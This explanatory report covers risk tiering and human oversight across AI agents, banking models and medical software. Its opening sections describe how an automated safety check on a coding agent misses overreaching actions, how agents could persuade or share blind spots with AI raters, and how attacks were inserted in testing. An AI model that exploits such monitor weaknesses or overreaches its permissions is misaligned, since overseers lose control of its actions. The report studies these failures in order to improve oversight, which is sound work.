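When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person decides instead. Anthropic later added a top tier of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the automated check is designed never to approve. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run it themselves.

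### The error rates of auto mode

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and on 1,000 invented attempts to send data to the wrong place.

| | Fast filter alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

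The slower check removes most of the false alarms but lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic accepted this because constant interruptions would lead users to turn off all checks again. The 17% figure is also uncertain because it represents only about nine of the 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

If an agent took 10,000 actions and ten of them overreached, these rates would mean about 40 harmless actions blocked and about two overreaching ones missed. After a wrongly blocked action, the agent usually has to make one more attempt. The harm from the two misses depends on whether they affected a scratch file or a customer database, which the error rate doesn't measure.

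Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent unchecked, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action. It calls it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for most individual and team plans in August, after a trial in which auto mode stopped more dangerous commands than paid testers did. The company still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An organisation that follows this advice needs to know which changes are high-stakes before the agent makes them, so it still has to rate some systems in advance even if it rates actions as the agent takes them.

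### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

Some proposals let an agent's record change the oversight for each kind of action. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes the usual progression in software engineering, in which an agent at first only makes proposals, then acts with human approval at important points, and eventually works alone within set permissions. The argument for adjusting oversight this way is that people know least about an agent at launch, so a tier fixed then leaves out what they learn later.

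In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes that security teams record such decisions in a table with one row for each workflow. An agent that removes fraudulent emails might be allowed to read every mailbox but need approval to delete a message, because it could permanently delete a genuine one. Each row lists the person accountable for the agent's actions, the events that would reopen the decision, and an expiry date, after which the agent's autonomy lapses unless someone renews it.

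An agent could also lose its freedom automatically. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. An agent reaches a level for one class of task by passing tests. It drops back if later tests or results in real use fall below the threshold, for example after an upgrade to its underlying model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares such minimum thresholds to aircraft certification and recommends stricter ones for more autonomous agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise makes an agent's authority depend on current evidence and operating conditions.

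Organisations often give an agent more freedom in several ways at once. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for less critical systems, and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies, after building central monitoring and a list of approved connections. The expansion therefore depends on these new safeguards as well as on the agents' record.

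Evidence of reliability accumulates quickly for common actions and slowly for rare ones. If an agent handles 300 refunds without an error, the hotel can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At 100 refunds a day, that takes three days. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 refunds without an error, or most of a year. If the hotel deletes a database twice a year, even 300 deletions would take 150 years. Earned autonomy therefore suits frequent, low-risk actions, while the most dangerous ones will mostly have to continue to require approval or stay banned. PegasusAI Studio also still requires approval for every job submission. Its developers would want evidence that the agent can do the work reliably without human correction before relaxing this requirement.

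The quality of past approvals matters too. If a manager has approved 500 refunds in a row without changing any, the agent may be excellent, or the manager may have stopped reading. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent already has more autonomy than its official tier allows. It recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and testing reviewers with planted errors that the system blocks before they can do harm. An organisation that skips these tests could give an agent more autonomy because its reviewer wasn't paying attention. Checking a sample of the refunds themselves would give better evidence about the agent.

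### Harmless steps that add up to harm

A rater who looks at one action at a time can approve every step of something harmful. Suppose a hotel lets its AI agent refund up to $50 without approval, and a fault leads the agent to refund $40 to each of 200 guests. Every refund is within the limit, but the hotel loses $8,000.

For money, the remedy is fairly simple, because amounts can be summed. A daily limit of $500 would stop the agent after 12 refunds. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses this kind of limit for the agent that runs its payroll. Each month, the human resources director authorises one payroll run and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. The hardware blocks anything outside the authorisation.

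An agent's uses of information are harder to add up across actions. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) gives examples of actions that look reasonable alone but may break a rule given what came before, such as copying a contact's phone number into calendar notes or the contents of a file into a chat. If many people can see the calendar, the agent has published a private number, even though no single step looked like publishing. Surapani and colleagues reviewed ten families of security mechanisms and found none that limits an agent's combined use of information to what its task needs. They consider this limit the least satisfied of their seven requirements for controlling agents.

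*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a partial answer. It distinguishes local violations, which a rater can recognise from the proposed action alone, from cumulative ones, which a rater can recognise only by knowing what happened earlier. A monitor keeps a trusted record of what the agent has read and what it has made from that material. If the agent turns customer invoices into a report and then tries to email the report to someone outside the company, the record shows that the report contains invoice data. This approach rates each action together with its history, which takes more storage and computing than checking the action alone.

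Ordinary errors also accumulate. If each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ* after *n* steps. At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds only about 61% of the time, although a rater would probably call the likelihood of failure low at every step. *From Determinism to Delegation* calls this estimate optimistic, because one error can cause others. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, so later steps order far too much or too little. Checking the figure, or comparing the size of the final order with previous months, would be more useful than approving each order separately, which would not help a reviewer who trusts the figure.

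### Context the rater cannot see

The risk of an action can depend on facts that do not appear in the action. Deleting a database is routine if it holds test data and disastrous if it holds the only copy of a hotel's bookings. The same command can store code in a company's private repository or publish it, depending on the destination. A rater who knows only the command has to guess, and will either block a lot of routine work or allow some disastrous actions.

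A person's permission is often the hardest fact to establish. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. *TRACE* (2026), which studies how automated raters judge long records of agents' work, finds related errors, including both missed dangers and false alarms. Most of the missed dangers were spread across several steps. The false alarms often came from words that sound dangerous, such as "disarm", in work that broke no rule. Avoiding these false alarms would require information about what the user had authorised.

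One remedy is to give the rater more information. Anthropic's check now receives facts such as whether a destination is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic made these changes mainly in response to tests in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety start-up, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions. Across all the attacks, the check now missed 7%, down from 12%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The added context clearly helped, although the attacks were artificial and more malicious than the agent's ordinary mistakes.

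Sometimes it is easier to find out what an action does than to predict it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems for coding agents in a test environment that can reverse a blocked command. A company with such an environment could let a command run on a temporary copy, look at what changed and decide whether to keep the result. This works for files and databases but not for emails or payments, which take effect outside the company's systems. The agent can ask the user before taking those actions, as long as it asks rarely enough that the user still reads the question.

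### One AI rating another

An automated rater may share the weaknesses of the agent it checks, particularly if both rely on similar models. The check in auto mode originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as those that power Claude Code. Ghanem explains the danger with a result from software engineering. Let *b* be the probability that the agent makes a mistake in a given situation and *t* the probability that the rater misses that mistake. Averaged over all situations, the probability that the agent makes a mistake and the rater misses it is:

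average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive if the situations that confuse the agent also tend to confuse the rater. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, the agent errs 1% of the time and the rater misses 10% of the errors. On hard tasks, the agent errs 9% of the time and the rater misses 50% of the errors. Multiplying the averages, 5% and 30%, gives an estimate of 15 missed errors per 1,000 tasks. The actual number is 23, because most of the agent's errors occur on hard tasks, where the rater misses a larger share of them.

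Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the actual number by the number expected if the failures were independent. Here the ratio is about 1.5. An organisation would have to measure it again whenever either model changes. Buying the rater from a different company may not be enough, since many models learn from the same public text and code. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

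Auto mode's 17% miss rate already includes some of this effect, because the 52 cases were real mistakes by Claude. The rate may still be too low, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, which leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the rater so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. That removes one way for an error to pass from agent to rater, but both could still make the same error independently.

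Defenders of automated rating can reply that human reviewers also make correlated mistakes, and that an imperfect rater can still be better than a tired person. They can also combine different kinds of check. A database permission that makes deletion impossible doesn't depend on judging whether the deletion is a good idea, so it cannot repeat the agent's misjudgement. IMDA prefers fixed limits of this kind to written instructions for the agent, especially for higher-risk actions, and recommends AI checks where risks are hard to define in rules. Ghanem adds that no combination of raters can correct a rule that leaves out an important case, since they all judge the action against the same rule. A person therefore still has to decide what the agent may do, answer for the results and be able to stop the agent.

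## Risk tiers in banking and credit

Banks sort their statistical models into risk tiers mainly to decide how thoroughly specialists should examine each one. People who had no part in building a top-tier model may test it for months, while a bottom-tier model gets a short check. The tier often does not directly affect whether a person approves each output. Under Canada's directive for federal departments, by contrast, the level determines who makes the final decision.

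The main factor in a model's risk tier is materiality, meaning how much money and how many customers depend on the model, and which legal duties the bank uses it to meet. Suppose a bank has one model that decides on $4 billion of consumer loans a year, another that screens payments for money laundering, and a third that forecasts visits to its branches. The loan model is material because of the money and customers that depend on it. The screening model is also material, because a fault in it could put the bank in breach of the law. The branch model is less material, because a wrong forecast would only make some customers queue for longer.

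The rating then determines how thoroughly specialists validate a model by checking its method and data and comparing its predictions with what happened. For the loan model, they might build a rival model and test both on groups such as self-employed applicants. For the branch forecast, comparing last year's predictions with actual visits could be enough.

### SR 11-7 and its replacement

In the United States, this practice grew out of SR 11-7, guidance issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It covered faulty models and sound models that banks use for the wrong purpose. Supervisors expected more rigorous validation where a model was complex or had a material effect on decisions. They also expected "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with enough independence and standing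 to get a model changed. SR 11-7 did not prescribe tiers, so banks devised their own.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with joint guidance, also known as the Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It is weaker than many rules on AI, because a bank's failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

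The new guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. It also leaves out software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that scores loan applicants, but not an agent that drafts a report on a customer or a simple rule that rejects every applicant who earns less than $30,000. The rule could wrongly reject more people than the model does, so this boundary depends more on the technique than on the harm. In April the agencies said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

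### The Canadian and Singaporean rating factors

Canada and Singapore have both issued newer guidelines that explicitly cover AI. The Canadian regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), released *Guideline E-23* on 11 September 2025 to replace a 2017 guideline for deposit-taking institutions (Austin and Ariganello, 2026, *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions New E-23 Model Risk Management*). The new guideline also covers insurers and takes effect on 1 May 2027.

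The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its AI risk management guidelines on 7 October 2026. Institutions should meet the first part from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028 (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). The guidelines cover all forms of AI, including agents, and MAS plans a further consultation on agents in 2027. The rating method below comes from MAS's November 2025 draft.

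| | Canada's Guideline E-23 | Singapore's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | Size, growth and importance of the portfolio; financial, operational and security effects; purpose; complexity or autonomy; reliability of data; effects on customers; regulatory risk | Impact, complexity and reliance |
| Risk that the bank rates | Inherent | Inherent and residual |
| Use of residual risk | Mainly for reports to senior management | Must be within the bank's risk appetite before launch |
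| Check on the rating | Independent reviewer can challenge it, and the approver affirms it | A designated control function has the final say |

OSFI comes close to the strict view that the stakes should come first. A model's inherent risk rating determines how often and how deeply reviewers examine it, how senior its approver must be, how closely staff monitor it and when they rate it again. OSFI doesn't expect banks to base this main oversight on residual risk. A bank can exempt models with negligible risk from most of these requirements if it has a robust process for approving and tracking the exemptions.

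Autonomy is the only factor through which human review could affect the Canadian rating, because OSFI does not define the term. As with Singapore's risk factors for agents, an officer's approval would lower the rating only under a broad definition. A narrow definition probably fits better, since OSFI considers controls only when assessing residual risk.

OSFI also defines model risk by the financial impact on the institution, including damage to its reputation, although the rating factors include effects on customers. In lending, a rating based only on the bank's losses can miss most of the harm. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 2,000 applicants a year, each of whom would have earned the bank $300. The bank loses $600,000, but if each applicant then borrows elsewhere at an extra cost of $1,500, the applicants lose $3 million.

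Singapore considers the human's role more explicitly, under the heading of reliance. According to Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises recommendations that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) made in 2024, reliance covers the autonomy a bank grants its AI and the involvement of humans. The consultancy Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) describes reliance in the later draft as the use of AI in mission-critical decisions and decisions that affect customers.

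Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* describes rating both inherent and residual risk. Comparing the two ratings lets a supervisor see how much risk a bank thinks its safeguards remove. But a bank could count the same reviewer twice if it treats human involvement as part of reliance, which affects the inherent rating. Suppose a model working alone would cause $1 million of harm a year and an officer would stop half of it. The bank might enter $500,000 as the inherent risk because the officer makes it less reliant on the model, then halve that for the officer's review and report a residual risk of $250,000. The correct residual figure is $500,000. The bank can avoid this error by rating reliance as if nobody reviewed the output.

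Security Boulevard's *Singapore AI Risk Guidelines and Capital Resilience* (2026) notes that a system can launch only if its residual risk falls within the bank's risk appetite. A bank that overestimates what the officer catches could therefore launch a system it should have held back. Giving a control function the final decision on the rating helps, provided its staff ask for evidence of what the officer catches.

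ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asia's financial markets, argued that complexity should not be a primary driver of the risk rating, because risk comes from how a bank uses AI, how far the bank relies on it and what effects it could have. A large language model used to tidy meeting notes is far more complex than a ten-line formula used to refuse loans, but it is also far less dangerous. However, complexity can make a fault harder to find, so it still belongs in the estimate of likelihood, and it affects which tests the validators need to run.

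The Singaporean timetable puts the rating before most of the controls. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the first part of the guidelines covers board oversight and risk management systems, and the later part covers controls throughout an AI system's life. In the draft, the materiality assessment was one of the risk management systems. Human oversight was one of the later controls and was to be proportionate to that assessment. If the final text keeps this arrangement, institutions will have to rate their AI up to a year before they must show that human oversight matches the rating.

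### Why EU law lists credit scoring but not fraud detection

The EU's AI Act classifies credit AI by the harm it could do to applicants. Its high-risk list includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, except AI used to detect financial fraud. Legislators explain in the preamble that a credit score can determine whether someone gets money, housing, electricity or a phone contract, and that scoring can repeat old patterns of discrimination.

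The preamble also excludes from the EU's list any model that calculates how much capital a bank must hold, because such a model doesn't decide what happens to any particular applicant. A bank regulator would probably put it in the top tier, because an error could leave the bank unable to absorb its losses.

The preamble states the exclusion for fraud detection but barely explains it. One likely reason is that these systems protect customers as well as banks. Another is that fraudsters keep changing their methods, so banks must update their models quickly, and the duties for high-risk systems could slow them down. A false alarm about a payment also tends to do less lasting harm than a refused mortgage.

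But the exception depends on the system's purpose, so it also applies when a false alarm does serious harm. If a lender's fraud model wrongly marks a genuine loan application as fake, the applicant loses the loan just as they would with a low credit score. The Act's human oversight duties would cover the credit model but not the fraud model. But a lender cannot avoid those duties by calling its credit model a fraud model, because software that predicts who will repay still evaluates creditworthiness.

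Data protection law continues to apply to both credit scoring and fraud monitoring. The preamble to the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant automated decision. After the SCHUFA judgment, a credit agency's score can itself count as the decision. The preamble also allows national or EU law to authorise automated decisions for monitoring fraud.

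### Refusing a loan

A loan refusal can be serious, but it is rarely urgent. A bank usually has hours or days to decide, so an officer can review a refusal before the applicant hears of it. Reviewing only refusals uses the officer's time well if the aim is to protect people from wrongful refusal, but it does not catch wrongful approvals, which can cost the bank money and leave the borrower with a debt they cannot repay.

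Validation cannot fully test a lending model, because a bank learns whether the people it accepted repay but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. If a model accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants, validators can compare its predictions with results for those 700. They have no results for the other 300, including any who were harmed by a wrongful refusal. The model could therefore look very accurate and still turn away many reliable borrowers.

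A bank can partly fix this by lending to a random sample of applicants just below its cut-off. If the model predicts that 20 of 100 such borrowers will default and only 5 do, it probably overestimates the risk of lending to people near the cut-off. The bank would lose money on some of these loans, and it would have to exclude anyone who clearly could not afford one. An officer reviewing applications can find individual mistakes, such as a misread income, but would rarely detect this kind of pattern.

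### Blocking a card payment

When a customer taps a card, the bank has to approve or decline the payment within seconds. This rules out human-in-the-loop oversight, as it does for Grab's matches, so the bank needs a rule for when the software may act alone.

Let *p* be the probability of fraud, *L* the loss if a fraudulent payment goes through, and *c* the cost to the customer of a wrongly blocked payment. Blocking has the lower expected cost when:

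*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*L* + *c*)

For a $400 payment and a wrongful block that costs the customer $10 in time and embarrassment, the threshold for blocking is a fraud probability of about 2.4%. The bank would be right to block at that threshold even though more than 97 of every 100 such payments are genuine. A reviewer who judged the software by how often its blocks were correct would rate it very poorly.

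The formula also explains what limits and fast reversal do in place of a reviewer:

| | Payment | Cost of a wrongful block | Block if the probability of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary block | $400 | $10 | 2.4% |
| Customer can confirm by phone and pay at once | $400 | $2 | 0.5% |
| Small payment | $20 | $10 | 33% |

A wrongful block does little harm if the bank can reverse it quickly, so the bank can block payments on weaker suspicion. For small payments, it makes more sense to let most suspicious ones through, with a daily limit so that a thief cannot make many of them. Reversals also show the bank which blocks were wrong, whereas it never gets this information about borrowers it refuses. A customer can confirm a blocked payment within a minute, and staff can use thousands of these replies to correct the model.

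An appeal is still necessary because the automatic route fails some customers. A thief who steals a bag may get both the card and the phone that receives the bank's message. A traveller whose only card stops working on a Friday night might miss a flight, which would cost far more than $10. These customers need weekend access to a person with the authority to restore the card.

The card model is still not low-risk, because a faulty update could block 100,000 customers in an hour. A bank could sensibly put it in the top tier and validate it as thoroughly as the loan model. Staff could also watch the share of payments it blocks and switch back to the previous version if that share suddenly jumps. Human judgement still protects customers, but staff exercise most of it before a payment is made and when they monitor many payments together.

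### Money laundering at DBS and a wealth memo at OCBC

Singapore's DBS Bank similarly lets its software determine which transactions are suspicious when screening for money laundering. Computer Weekly's *Singapore updates model AI governance framework* reports that, in a 2020 case, the bank used the matrix of probability and severity from PDPC's framework and chose human-over-the-loop oversight.

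This choice suits the volume of transactions, but the value of the oversight depends on which transactions people review. Suppose a bank handles a million transactions, 100 of which involve laundering, and its model flags 2,000, including 80 of the 100. Staff who investigate every alert can clear the 1,920 innocent transactions, but they will not find the 20 laundering transactions that the model missed, because they review only what it flags.

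Random sampling barely helps, because staff who checked 1,000 of the 998,000 unflagged transactions would have about a 2% chance of finding even one of the 20 payments the system missed. It is better to sample the transactions that scored just below the alert threshold. If 10 of the missed payments are among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged transactions, checking 1,000 of those 5,000 would find two on average, enough to suggest that the threshold is too high.

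Appeals are also a poor safeguard against mistakes in anti-money-laundering checks. The law commonly forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, so a customer whose transfer is stuck may never learn why and cannot correct the mistake. The bank's own staff have to catch these false alarms, unlike card fraud alerts, which a cardholder can clear with one tap.

OCBC, another Singaporean bank, chose closer oversight for a task that helps it comply with the same laws. Staff at its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, write source-of-wealth memos, which explain how clients became rich, so that the bank can judge whether their money is legitimate. According to IMDA, the bank built a system of AI agents that reads tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then drafts the memos using internal guidelines and benchmarks. The bank wanted more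 consistent analysis and less manual work.

The agents have narrow tasks (extracting facts, drafting and checking) and start only when a set workflow triggers them. They cannot assign a risk rating or decide whether to accept a client or grant credit. People review the work at critical points, including after the agents assess the income and financial documents, and must approve the final memo.

It makes sense for reviewers to check the facts before relying on the memo, because a polished draft can hide an early mistake. If an agent reads a dividend of $200,000 as $2 million, the memo may still be a convincing account of the client's fortune, and a reviewer who reads only the memo has no reason to doubt it. A reviewer who compares the extracted figure with the dividend statement can find the error in seconds. An omission is harder to catch, since a memo can leave out a loan that paid for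 the client's property and still contain only true sentences.

The two banks' choices differ mainly because of time and volume. Missing a launderer could be equally serious in either case, but a relationship manager can spend an afternoon on one wealthy client's memo, while there are too many bank transfers to give each that much time. If the banks had chosen the mode of oversight by the stakes alone, DBS would have needed a person to approve every transfer, or OCBC could have let its memos through unread.

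### How banks tier their AI in practice

In 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) reviewed the use of AI at key banks and published its findings in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*. Most of the banks had standards for developing, validating and deploying AI. MAS recommended that banks rate the materiality of their AI so that they could apply controls proportionately. In March 2026, it published a handbook with case studies, developed with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms.

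In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, nearly 120 financial firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low materiality and 16% as high. About 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% involved fully autonomous decisions.

These figures suggest that firms reserve the top tier for a minority of uses and seldom let AI make decisions entirely on its own. However, the firms rated their own uses, and the figures count uses rather than the customers affected. A bank with 99 tools for summarising documents and one model that makes all its mortgage decisions would report that 1% of its AI uses were high-risk, though that one model could affect every mortgage applicant.

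## Risk tiers in medicine

Regulators define the risk tiers in medicine, whereas banks mostly design their own. A manufacturer that wants to sell diagnostic software works out which tier the software falls in, and that tier determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs and who examines it. Much medical software only provides information, so the doctor's role often affects its tier.

### The 2014 grid

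The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, set out a grid for rating medical software in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The grid covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device, such as a phone app that analyses photographs of moles. It isn't binding, but the US regulator still refers companies to it.

One framework sorts medical software into four risk categories based on the patient's condition and how much the software's output matters to the decision. Category IV has the highest impact on patients and Category I the lowest.

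| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It is serious if an accurate diagnosis is vital to avoid an unnecessary procedure such as a biopsy, or if timely treatment matters for preventing irreversible long-term harm. An output used to treat or diagnose leads to action immediately or soon. One used to drive care guides the next test or treatment, and one used to inform care triggers no near-term action.

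IMDRF's own examples include three products that show how the grid works:

- Software that analyses the growth pattern of a skin lesion and diagnoses it as malignant or benign is in Category IV (critical, diagnoses).
- Software that photographs a lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement the other information a doctor uses, is in Category III (critical, drives care).
- Software that stores old blood pressure readings for a doctor to look at later is in Category I (serious, informs care).

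The two skin products deal with the same disease and could contribute to the same missed cancer. The second is in a lower category only because it leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. Under the grid, a human's role can lower the category only so far, since software for a critical condition never falls below Category II.

The user also affects the choice of row. IMDRF's definition of a serious condition assumes that treatment is not usually urgent, which gives the user a chance to notice a wrong recommendation. If lay people use the software for a serious condition without a specialist's support, the condition counts as critical. Software that diagnoses a serious condition would be in Category III in a clinic and Category IV in a patient's home. A rater can credit the same doctor twice, in the column for making the decision and in the row for having time to catch a mistake.

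The grid doesn't account for how often the software is wrong, so a program that misreads one scan in five gets the same category as one that misreads one in 500. This makes sense if the category is meant to determine how much testing the software needs, because nobody knows the error rate before the tests.

### What the 2025 document added

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the grid and leaves its categories alone. It also covers software inside physical devices, and it lists features that a manufacturer should consider describing before rating the product, such as who will use it, where, and whether they can evaluate its reasoning. One of these features is autonomy, which has four degrees:

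- **Non-autonomous:** the user considers the output when making a decision.
- **Supervised:** the output takes effect without approval, but a user is watching and can stop it.
- **Conditionally autonomous:** the output takes effect by itself only in some cases, as when software clears normal scans and sends abnormal ones to a clinician.
- **Autonomous:** the output takes effect without any user intervention.

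The first two correspond to human-in-the-loop and human-over-the-loop. The 2014 grid does not make this distinction, so its "treats or diagnoses" column can include both a diagnosis that a doctor reads before acting and one that nobody checks.

The 2025 document also advises manufacturers to categorise the risk before they put any risk controls in place, and not to use residual risk. Because experts don't agree on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, it suggests setting that probability to 1 and estimating the risk from other factors.

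Suppose a program calculates drug doses for a hospital, and its manufacturer believes that one dose in 10,000 will be wrong. Before launch, that figure may be little better than a guess. IMDRF suggests that the rater assume the program has calculated a wrong dose and consider the consequences, including how likely the dose is to reach the patient and how badly it could hurt them.

With that last estimate, human actions affect the rating again. If a pharmacist normally checks every dose, the rater could treat the check as part of the setting in which the program works. If the manufacturer requires the check to make the program safer, it is a risk control, and the rater should leave it out. The car standard ISO 26262 similarly counts the driver but not a backup computer. The pharmacist's check is harder to classify because it could arguably be either part of the setting or a risk control.

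### Rule 11 in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts more weight on the consequences of a decision. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious decline in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they could cause death or an irreversible decline. Software that monitors the body's processes is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs and changes in them could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in Class I.

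Manufacturers can certify most Class I software themselves, but an independent body has to assess software in Class IIa or above. Medical AI that needs this outside assessment is also classed as high-risk under the AI Act.

Rule 11, as worded, does not lower software's class when a doctor reviews its output. Read literally, it puts a program that photographs skin lesions for a doctor in Class III, along with one that makes the diagnosis, because a missed melanoma can kill. EU guidance from 2019 softens this by matching the classes to the IMDRF grid. It puts software that diagnoses a critical condition in Class III and software that drives care for one in Class IIb. Software that only informs a decision about a minor condition stays in Class IIa, even though it is in the grid's lowest category. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation, including Rule 11,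 that would allow more software into the lower classes.

### When US law does not treat software as a device

In the United States, the human's role can take software out of device regulation altogether. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it reads them in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

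1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

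The FDA recommends that a developer meet the fourth criterion by identifying the intended users and required inputs, and by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also show the professional which facts about the patient matter and whether any expected information is missing.

In two of the FDA's examples, whether a program counts as a device depends on the information it gives the doctor. Both programs rank treatments by analysing outcomes in clinical studies. The first ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient and isn't a device, because it gives the doctor the full study reports, the basis for the ranking and the studies that best match the patient. The second ranks treatments for depression and is a device, because it provides neither the full reports nor the best-matching studies.

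The professional also needs enough time to review the software's recommendation. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, and notes that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. It regulates a program that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during a lung transplant, but does not intend to enforce device rules on one that estimates the risk of dying within a year of the transplant to help doctors and patients plan.

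Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the earlier guidance had placed this time limit under the third criterion, and that the FDA still hasn't defined "time critical". In the FDA's examples, software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours remains regulated, while software that gives a general estimate of future risk does not. The examples don't settle cases in between, such as software that predicts a heart attack in the next week.

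The FDA issued the revision on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for changes of this size. The commissioner at the time said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The FDA issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January.

None of the four criteria concerns severity. The program that ranks chemotherapy drugs is exempt, even though the wrong choice can kill a patient. A program that diagnoses sinus infections from the sound of a cough is a device, because it analyses a signal. However, the exemption does not cover software that meets the criteria for the highest class of device, and the health secretary can withdraw it from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

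The exemption also depends on what the software lets doctors do, whether or not they do it. The chemotherapy program stays exempt even if a doctor with 12 minutes for each patient never opens the study reports. The FDA says that some developers may need to run usability tests, which could show that doctors can find and understand the evidence, but not that they will look for it when they are busy. Experiments have found that wrong AI advice can mislead even experienced doctors. The advantage of this rule, as with the EU's narrow exceptions, is that an inspector can check the program itself.

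### An eye test without a doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image or the result. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

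The device couldn't have qualified for the US exemption, because it analyses images. On the 2014 grid it would probably be in Category III, since it diagnoses a condition that is serious but usually progresses slowly.

Because no doctor would correct the result, the evidence had to show that the software was accurate on its own. Abràmoff and colleagues described the main trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of photographing retinas operated the system. The researchers compared its results with those of an expert reading centre that used more detailed images. They had set targets in advance of 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without it who test negative).

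Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The system found 173 of them (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%).

A specialist examines the people the system refers, so false alarms mostly waste time and cause worry. Nobody reviews the negative results, which included 25 people with the disease. Their main protection is the next annual test. If each test independently missed 12.6% of cases, only 1.6% would be missed twice in a row, but the software may well misread the same unusual retina both times.

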